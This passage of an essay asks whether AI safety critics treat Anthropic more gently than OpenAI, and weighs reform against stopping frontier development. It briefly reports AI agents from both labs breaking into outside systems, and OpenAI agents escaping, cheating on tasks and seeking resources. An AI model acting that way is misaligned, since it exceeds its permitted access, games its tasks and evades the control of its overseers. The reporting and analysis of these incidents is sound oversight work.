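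If employees had to criticize their own company before criticizing another, many would stay silent, since some risk their jobs or have signed contracts that limit what they can say. It seems fairer to ask them to name their employer, as Barak did, and to say how it performs on the same point. Barak could have written that OpenAI published its cards late but did publish them. Employees who aren't free to discuss their employer's record can say so, and readers can look it up.

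Labs can do business with each other as well as compete. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of xAI's Colossus data center, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Because xAI is now both a rival and a supplier, an Anthropic employee may have a commercial reason either to criticize it or to say nothing about it.

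## Testing whether Anthropic is criticized too gently

Barak and Marks were harder on xAI than on their own employers. Some people make a similar complaint about the AI safety community as a whole. They say its members have so many friends and former colleagues at Anthropic that they forgive the company for things they would condemn at OpenAI.

The claim that Anthropic is criticized too gently can be tested by checking whether it draws less criticism than another lab that does much the same thing. Fewer people might object, or they might object later, in milder words or with smaller demands. Whether Anthropic behaves badly is a separate question, since a company can behave fairly well and still receive less criticism than it deserves. Most of what critics have published about Anthropic concerns its conduct. Proof that it broke a promise doesn't show that critics were gentle with it, unless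 another lab broke a similar promise and was criticized more harshly.

An experiment could separate the two charges. Suppose 200 members of the community read the same account of a lab weakening its safety policy. Half are told that the lab is OpenAI and half that it is Anthropic, and all rate the conduct from 0 (harmless) to 10 (disgraceful). If the average is 7 for OpenAI and 5.5 for Anthropic, the name alone accounts for the 1.5-point gap. Part of that gap might be reasonable, because readers know about each company's past. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, so the evidence has to come from real events, which never match exactly.

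### Early claims about the frontier

The oldest complaint is that Anthropic said it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and then did. Zarkesh, the former research infrastructure lead, says the company's position changed gradually. It was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

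Anthropic's documents broadly support this. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. But Anthropic also argued in the statement that safety research needs frontier models, so the statement was not a promise to stay behind permanently.

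Some people heard a stronger promise in private. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its peers on most common benchmarks. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had written in a post he later deleted that he understood Anthropic to have ruled out advancing the frontier in this way. Someone else recalled a long conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 that left the same impression. Others replied that an impression is much weaker than a commitment, and that the community may have believed what it wanted to believe. No one has produced a written promise, so the documents show that Anthropic changed its position but not that it broke its word.

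One member of the community recalled raising the matter in a group that included Anthropic employees. The others agreed it was a bit strange, and the conversation moved on. He later regretted letting it drop, because he thought the matter extremely important. This is one person's memory of a single conversation, but it illustrates a plausible way for friendship to soften criticism without anyone asking for silence.

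### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned state regulator and rely more on penalties after harm than on enforcement beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

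Amodei gave a fuller account in December 2026, after Charlie Bullock complained that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Amodei believed in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He said he personally wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

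Critics are right that Anthropic weakened SB 1047. Amodei argues that only a weaker bill had a chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed the weaker bill anyway, so the concessions did not achieve their purpose, though Amodei could not have known this when he proposed them. SB 1047 is poor evidence that critics favor Anthropic, because OpenAI opposed even the amended bill outright and so deserved harsher criticism.

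### Two posts from 2025

In 2025 two writers tried to assemble the whole record. One of them, Remmelt Ellen, argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had been speeding up AI since before the company existed. Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several colleagues who worked on those models also co-founded Anthropic. This is easy to confirm, since Anthropic listed GPT-3 among its team's achievements when it introduced itself. It is harder to settle whether the work was reckless. Ellen defined safety as limiting a system's potential for harm, and conceded that two of his five sections would be less useful to readers who rejected that definition.

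Ellen also criticized the early investors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large financing round, corrected a detail about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares after that round. He thought critics were wrong to imply that AI would not happen without his money. But he thought it was fair to complain that people worried about AI should not all be investing in it, and said he was open to changing his policy.

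Later that year Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He accused its leaders of misleading people, shifting their positions toward OpenAI's, and lobbying to block or dilute useful regulation. He urged employees to ask Amodei, the policy team and the board hard questions. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 supports the claim about diluting regulation. But Anthropic also backed SB 53, the weaker California transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025, so it is unlikely to have wanted only to block regulation.

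Readers of Samin's post disagreed about its method more than its facts. Some praised him for putting so much in one place. One critic of the post agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things but thought Samin was trying to lower trust in the company rather than work out what had happened. For example, Samin did not examine how often a change of position meant deception and how often it meant that a leader had changed his mind. The critic would have preferred a few well-supported claims to many that left a "miasma of distrust". This response shows that Samin's harsh criticism of Anthropic met resistance, but asking for better evidence is favoritism only if people ask less of OpenAI's critics.

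### The February 2026 revision of the RSP

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releasing a model if safeguards were not ready. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor had already released one.

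When Anthropic released the new policy, it also assessed the old one. It credited the old policy with stronger safeguards, with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with an idea that California and New York later wrote into law. But it also said that the old policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous each model was, and that governments had acted slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said he was "affirmatively excited" about it. He thought the old policy had perverse effects that would grow as models became more capable, and that no voluntary policy could keep the risk low.

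Some readers were less forgiving about the timing. One complaint was that the problem had been obvious for months while Anthropic kept raising money and hiring from the community without admitting it. Heidy Khlaaf, who is outside the community, argued in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought it had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its products could do now.

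In a footnote added to the policy in October 2024, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Few people noticed the change. The commitment that Anthropic dropped in 2026 had therefore been conditional for more than a year, so the revision was less abrupt than critics suggested. It also means that many of those critics had been praising a stronger promise than the one in force.

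### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's reply

The revision came up again in October 2026, when Calvin listed nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz reproduced the list and Amodei's reply. The table shows each item with Amodei's answer.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house team designing chips | Ordinary business |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
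| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| The revised RSP | Needed for flexibility |
| A second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals | Could have been handled better |
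| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord on AI | Could have been handled better |
| The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three and pointed out that the four business items came before his call for the industry to slow down. Calvin's point about the letter to Congress was well supported. In September, Anthropic itself judged the models' behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

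In reply, Amodei listed measures he said had been costly for Anthropic. They included its support for SB 53 and for controls on chip exports, its strict filtering of dangerous biology requests, the delayed release of its Mythos model, its clash with the US Department of War, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the shares it had put into its Public Benefit Fund. Mowshowitz accepted that these had cost the company a good deal, but thought other considerations had forced the company into several of them.

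Amodei said that much of what Calvin criticized followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for many years. He wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...". This is hard to reconcile with the caution of 2023, and it supports Zarkesh's account of how the position changed.

The exchange is a weak test of whether Anthropic is criticized too gently. OpenAI also designs chips, signs enormous computing deals and uses its models to speed up research, but Calvin was measuring Anthropic against its own claims about itself. Few people would write such a list about a company that had never claimed to be careful.

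### The MisAnthropic Statement

A much larger group made the same comparison the following month in the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories note that Anthropic itself has warned that recursive self-improvement could put too much power in a few hands or produce AI that people cannot control, but say that it still "races to build it first". They accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. A preamble explains that they name only Anthropic because, although its rivals are in the same race, it is in their view the only one that presents itself as a safety company and profits from the reputation.

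The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, organized the statement and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The opening lines of Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) make clear that the timing was deliberate. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

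The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Signatories from AI safety include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and Samin. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Hendrycks said the coalition disagreed on almost everything else (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

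The statement is harder to interpret because such a wide coalition signed it. Safety advocates think the regulation Anthropic wants is too weak, while many accelerationists and open-source developers think it is too strong and would shut out competitors. Both groups can sign a sentence that calls it self-serving, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people in AI safety have turned against the company.

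Constantin lists three charges that the Center for AI Safety added in its announcement:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. There is no contradiction in admitting that a technology is both dangerous and profitable, and Nolan notes that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The stronger objection is that the company goes ahead anyway.
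- It weakened the RSP in February. This is true, but "quietly" is a poor description of a change that Anthropic published with a long explanation. The word fits an earlier change better. In May 2025, about a week before it released a model that needed stronger security, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by some insiders.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. SB 1047 and the draft federal bill support this. The statement leaves out SB 53 and Anthropic's later work on state laws. Amodei says the company has pushed for stronger bills than SB 53 in five states and played a key part in the Illinois law.

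Anthropic appears not to have answered the statement point by point. On the wider split, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision of AI systems that put "safety and humans at the center".

Some safety researchers object to singling out Anthropic at all. One wrote that he had made a mistake by being too critical of the company specifically. He still thought building superintelligence was bad, but he would rather that people determined to do it worked at Anthropic, because it has a better safety culture than OpenAI and makes sacrifices to show that it cares. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critic listed the arguments for Anthropic before attacking its strategy, including that it influences policy and has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The statement has no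 such list, though it is only three sentences long and has little room for one.

The organizer also has ties to one of Anthropic's rivals. Hendrycks was advising xAI on safety in 2025, and Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded xAI. xAI scored far lower than Anthropic in the AI Safety Index but has not faced a comparable statement. None of this makes the accusations against Anthropic false, but a reader who discounts praise from Anthropic's friends should also discount criticism from people linked to its rivals.

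### Nate Soares's argument

The day after the statement, Soares published his own argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He began with the usual defense of the labs, that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He wasn't sure whether this can justify building something that threatens everyone's life. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

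This requires more of Anthropic than good safety tests. If its leaders believe that competition forces them to take a terrible risk, they should be trying hard to end the competition and telling the public plainly how bad things are. Soares thought Amodei had failed to speak that plainly in an interview that September. When Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked instead about Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost at once. Soares wrote that Amodei came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high".

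Amodei's description of Coxon had some basis. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon had said he did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks. But Amodei did not answer the question, and his company soon gave investors a blunter warning in its prospectus than he had given television viewers.

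Soares's argument would apply to any lab head who admits the danger and builds the technology anyway. Anthropic is more exposed to it because its leaders have admitted the danger more often. They might reply that Amodei's calls for slower development and new laws are attempts to change the circumstances. The dispute would then be about whether they are trying hard enough.

### Three comparisons with OpenAI

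Anthropic and OpenAI have each made their safeguards depend on what competitors do, had AI agents break into outside systems, and faced an open letter at a turning point for the company. The last column of the table is a judgement based on public reactions, because nobody has counted them.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who drew more criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards made to depend on competitors | April 2025 | October 2024, and more fully in February 2026 | OpenAI in 2025 more than Anthropic in 2024, but Anthropic most of all in 2026 |
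| Agents breaking into outside systems | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Four incidents, disclosed from July to September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Open letter | On its restructuring, April 2025 | On its share listing, November 2026 | Anthropic |

The closest comparison is between the two companies' safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The change made news, and Steven Adler accused the company of quietly reducing a different commitment in the same document. Anthropic had added a very similar provision in a footnote in October 2024, and almost nobody noticed. This difference in reaction is the best evidence that Anthropic is criticized too gently, although a footnote is easier to miss than a headline change, and OpenAI was better known. When Anthropic went further in February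 2026, it was criticized more harshly than OpenAI had been, including by one of the AI Safety Index's experts.

The break-ins are a weaker comparison because OpenAI's was worse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a September review of the year since the book of that name, devotes most of a long paragraph to OpenAI. It describes swarms of agents that got loose, cheated on tasks and looked for resources, and states that OpenAI came "kinda-sorta clean" only at the end of July. It mentions a similar Anthropic incident in parentheses. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien are all closely associated with MIRI, which wants every lab to stop, so affection for Anthropic is unlikely to explain the difference. Members of Congress sent both companies similar letters.

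The open letter about OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from ending its nonprofit's control. Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI employees signed it. It had far fewer signatures than the statement against Anthropic, but it made a specific legal demand to officials who could act on it, and OpenAI announced within weeks that the nonprofit would keep control. The statement about Anthropic is angrier and broader, and it doesn't ask anyone in particular to act.

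OpenAI's exit contracts also caused more outrage in 2024 than Anthropic's did, but the cases weren't equivalent, because OpenAI's contracts put at risk shares that departing staff already owned. That leaves one well-matched pair, from 2024, in which critics were gentler on Anthropic. Later pairs either show harsher criticism of Anthropic or can be explained without favoritism. A fair test would need many more pairs, chosen by someone who had not yet seen the reactions.

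### Ties, better conduct or greater openness

If ties explain any gentleness, people with ties should criticize the same event more mildly than people without them. The statement's website displays about 90 signatories, none of whom gives an affiliation with METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Coefficient Giving. This fits the theory, as does Hendrycks's claim that some groups feared for their relationships or funding. But evaluators have good reason not to sign a statement against any company they may have to assess, and they might well have refused to sign one about OpenAI too.

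Ties to Anthropic can't explain why the tone of criticism changed over time. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* treated weaker safety commitments mainly as a result of competitive pressure on every developer. A company that held back alone could fall behind without making anyone much safer, and each company that loosened its rules put pressure on the others to follow. Eight months later the same organization called Anthropic reckless, though its ties to the company had not obviously changed. By then, Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, its draft bill had leaked, and it was about to sell shares to the public. The March issue also covered Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, and sympathy for the company in that dispute may have held some critics back.

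Better conduct probably explains part of the milder treatment of Anthropic in earlier years. CA23 dislikes Anthropic's strategy but thinks its models are obviously better behaved in everyday use than OpenAI's. However, the AI Safety Index put Anthropic only slightly ahead of OpenAI overall and gave both companies a D+ for existential safety. The grades therefore give little reason to attack OpenAI and spare Anthropic over the danger that most worries this community.

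In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) says he thinks Anthropic tends to gain power in any way that does not make it look bad, or at least not worse than Sam Altman. He adds that it has made serious sacrifices and that many people there are sincere. If critics also judge Anthropic by comparison with OpenAI, it could escape blame by staying only slightly better, even if both are getting worse.

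Anthropic's greater openness should produce more criticism of it, since critics have more to work with. In its review of Anthropic's early 2026 risk report, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, and used that evidence to show that the report's argument was inadequate. The extra criticism that openness produces can hide gentler treatment. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have ten faults, Anthropic discloses eight and OpenAI four, and critics publish eight pieces about each lab. The totals are equal, but critics have written two pieces for each known fault at OpenAI and only one for each at Anthropic.

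### Whether the charge is out of date

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the draft bill had put the company on the defensive by October 2026. In November, Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". It is now hard to argue that the community as a whole treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. Both companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic has faced harsher collective criticism over it.

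Some of the harsher criticism in 2026 is a result of Anthropic's success. A company worth around $1 trillion with some of the most capable models in the world could do more harm than the small lab that trailed OpenAI in 2022, so critics would have had reason to pay it more attention even if its conduct had stayed the same. The harsher criticism also doesn't show that critics were tough enough earlier. If they were too soft between 2022 and 2024, when Anthropic was recruiting heavily from their circle, people may have taken jobs there because of assurances that nobody had pressed the company to put in writing.

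It is still plausible that people with something to lose criticize Anthropic too gently. Most of the loudest critics in 2026 were campaigners, academics and former employees, while evaluators, grantmakers and nonprofits hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff said much less in public. One could test this quieter group alone by recording how quickly and bluntly each organization responds the next time Anthropic and OpenAI make the same mistake.

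## Choosing what to demand: safer development or a stop

The MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of many things but didn't ask anyone in particular to act. Most critics do want something from the company they criticize. Reformists ask for better testing, stronger security, fuller disclosure or outside checks. Abolitionists ask the company to stop development because they believe no existing safeguard is enough to justify it.

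Reformists and abolitionists can disagree about whether an event was a success. When Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, a reformist could count that as a win, while an abolitionist might see a setback if it made people more comfortable with the company's next model. Abolitionists succeed when companies halt development, or when a law, a treaty or a change in public opinion makes a halt more likely.

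### The case for reform

The reformist argument has three premises:

1. If one company stops, others will build powerful AI anyway.
2. The danger depends on how they build it.
3. Outsiders can get companies to build it more safely.

If all three premises are true, critics can lower the risk by pressing for better conduct. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the second premise. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on a developer's safeguards, how carefully it trains a model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Abolitionists can accept this and still think that even the most careful lab is too dangerous.

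They have more to say against the first premise. Suppose someone at a careful lab puts the chance of disaster at 15% if their lab builds very powerful AI first and 30% if a rival does. If the careful lab has a 40% chance of being first, the overall risk is:

(0.4 × 15%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 24%

Without the careful lab the risk would be 30%, so joining the race seems to cut it by six percentage points. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra speed adds more than six points, the careful lab has raised the overall risk, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals.

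Some abolitionists reject this kind of calculation altogether. One compared it to murder, arguing that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you still may not try to kill him yourself using a method slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of the labs replied that refusing to kill someone normally leaves the person alive, whereas a lab that refuses to race may change nothing.

Both objections concern whether a careful lab should exist. A reformist critic doesn't have to settle that, because they can think Anthropic should never have joined the race and still want it to fix its security. The critic does need the third premise, which some people doubt. They argue that a company that needs billions of dollars from investors will keep a safety promise only until keeping it becomes expensive.

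### The case for a stop

The abolitionist argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI that is much more capable than people, and no safeguard on offer would be enough.
2. Each company in the race pushes the others to go faster.
3. A company that meets detailed requests looks responsible, which makes the race seem legitimate.
4. Enough public pressure could bring about a halt.

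The third premise explains why some abolitionists object to reformist requests rather than just finding them inadequate. But a detailed request can also damage a company's reputation. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report, for example, did little to make the company look safer. The effect on legitimacy probably depends on whether critics publicize failures as much as successes.

The best reply to abolitionists is that a halt by one company, or one country, may not reduce the risk much. Supporters of a unilateral halt answer that if Anthropic closed a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, the public and the staff of other labs might take the danger far more seriously. One supporter guessed that progress would take five to ten years longer if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. That guess assumes other developers mostly follow those three and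 could not easily replace them.

### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That September, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a less drastic approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), under which developers would adopt policies stating when they would have to stop until their protections improved. METR thought good policies would significantly reduce the risk if developers adopted them widely, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic published its own policy the same month. People then argued about whether such policies would lead to a pause or replace one.

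Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea, gave it qualified support in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He admitted that this could still leave a 1% risk of extinction, and thought it reasonable to complain that private companies imposing such a risk were not "responsible". He believed that a lasting, global and enforced pause, covering hardware as well as training, would reduce the risk further, but that a pause only in the West might not, because chips would keep improving and development could move to places with weaker rules. One commenter on the post called the tenfold estimate "wild", arguing that much of the difference between good and bad outcomes comes from how hard the underlying problem is.

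Holden Karnofsky went further in supporting a pause. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if people built advanced AI soon on the existing path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI capabilities and building the hardware for large training runs. It would resume only when it could go a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and the process might take decades.

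But he feared that campaigning for this might produce only a partial pause. Researchers might move to other countries, or a ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips. When such a ban ended, progress could be faster than if there had been no pause. He thought an American moratorium on training larger models would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first, but that one imposed by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He liked scaling policies because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that certain findings would justify a pause.

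In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), who had worked on Anthropic's scaling policy, tried to win over the pause campaigners. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. He envisaged labs adopting such policies voluntarily and governments then making them mandatory. Eventually, a lab with a model that might be able to seize control would have to stop scaling until it could show that it understood the model well enough to rule this out.

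Siméon Campos, who had worked on technical standards for AI, opposed the whole framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared it with the nuclear industry. American regulators require a reactor design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The scaling policies set no such limit on risk, but named capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, such as helping most people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether a model that could help only 10% of them would be fine.

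Campos was also alarmed by what he called the white knight clause, an exemption that would let a developer continue past its own limits if it believed a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. He argued that the exemption would destroy the commitment, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He predicted that labs would not adopt ambitious policies unless governments forced them to. Instead, they would lobby for weak ones by claiming that a pause was unrealistic, and policymakers would have trouble telling the difference.

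### How the predictions turned out

Hubinger was right that other labs would follow Anthropic, and some states later wrote part of the idea into law. But those laws mainly require companies to publish their frameworks and report incidents. They do not require a company to stop when its model reaches a certain level, which was the part of Hubinger's plan that resembled a pause.

Campos was right about the exemption, as Anthropic and OpenAI both later weakened their commitments in this way. One of the advantages Hubinger had listed helps explain why. He expected companies to accept strict conditions that applied only to future models, because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. By 2026 those models had arrived, and keeping the commitments would have meant risking present profits.

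Campos's complaint about vague thresholds has also held up, since most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer informative by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Hubinger's path assumed that researchers would understand models deeply before the most dangerous ones arrived, but by his own account, Anthropic still had no plan in September 2026.

Christiano's tenfold estimate remains untested, because it was about very good policies and no lab appears to have kept to one that strict. Campos also asked forecasters and researchers to guess the annual chance of extinction from a model at the level where Anthropic required stronger safeguards. They put it at several percent, with some going as high as 5%. Anthropic first released a model with those safeguards in May 2025. Even at 5% a year, humanity would have had about a 93% chance of surviving the next year and a half, so its survival is only weak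 evidence that the guesses were too pessimistic.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated break-ins by their models. Supporters of scaling policies had planned for thresholds in those policies to trigger pauses, but Fortune linked this decision to the break-ins and to growing alarm among lab employees. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

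Karnofsky's hope for a broad consensus fared better than the policies meant to create it. He had written that the most valuable step was simply to agree that the world must prepare for a pause. In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees said something very close to this.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, about a week after news of the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop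 the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic had the most with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one estimate that week, about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed. The letter therefore can't be taken as the view of most of the companies' staff, though people who didn't sign may not have disagreed with it.

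The letter names no company and accuses nobody, so it isn't public criticism in the sense used here. It also doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. This made it easy for companies to support, and both Anthropic and OpenAI did. The two had taken different positions the month before, when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI insisted that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

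Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the letter existed but thought it was "softpedaling". The signatories began by writing that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

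Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He praised the word "pace" because people could sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger or whether to slow down yet. The signatories did disagree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed said she was against stopping. But the broad wording also lets a company endorse the letter without changing anything it does.

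Readers disagreed about whether it would work. One argued that employees' letters succeed when they pressure the employees' own managers, and that the US government would not hand decisions about an important technology to an international body. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that policymakers know they lack expertise, so a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

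Some politicians soon asked for more than the employees had. In a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. This directed the demand at the companies again, rather than the government. It also asked competitors to cooperate on slowing down, which one of the letter's signatories had already warned could raise antitrust problems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even labs that want to slow down don't think they can risk doing so alone.

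### A speed limit or a ban

Amodei made his own call for a slowdown that September. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, several major developers backed it. Others didn't think a company should lead the effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead when it starts, so it matters who designs it even if Amodei is sincere.

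His second essay, published on 30 November, was more specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, breaks the proposed legislation into five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- evaluators must work inside the labs with employee-like access
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement
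- governments must be able to pace the frontier, including by blocking risky training

Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every generation had to wait that long, there could be at most four to six successive generations in a year. A company might get around the limit by making many smaller improvements, so a regulator would have to define "much stronger" carefully. Amodei opposes a general pause.

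Amodei also announced some voluntary steps. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but perhaps not much of a slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei still asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

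The crowd outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November wanted to prohibit the use of AI for AI research, which Amodei wanted to slow down. Ban RSI, the organizer, demands on its page *Their IPO. Our lives* that "the next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research". The page also quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company admitted that this use could be a considerable safety risk and said it was considering updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control.

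The ban would restrict the labs much more than the speed limit would, since they already rely on AI for part of their research. But it is narrower than a complete stop, because people could still build more powerful models themselves. Progress would probably be slower, and the protesters would have removed the danger they fear most. Someone who thinks any much more capable AI would be uncontrollable would want more than the ban.

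Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and joined the protest in November, moving from one demand to the other in less than four months. The campaign has since turned to lawmakers as well, and Ban RSI has invited people to a rally at the California State Capitol (*Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*). Most advocates have stayed with conventional methods. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

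### Where the main groups stand

The table sorts some of these groups by what they ask for in public. Individual members may want more or less than their group does.

| Who | Stated demand | Would frontier development continue? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Access, the right to publish, and limits tied to what models can do | Yes, while protections keep up |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | Tools for a coordinated slowdown | Yes, until governments use the tools |
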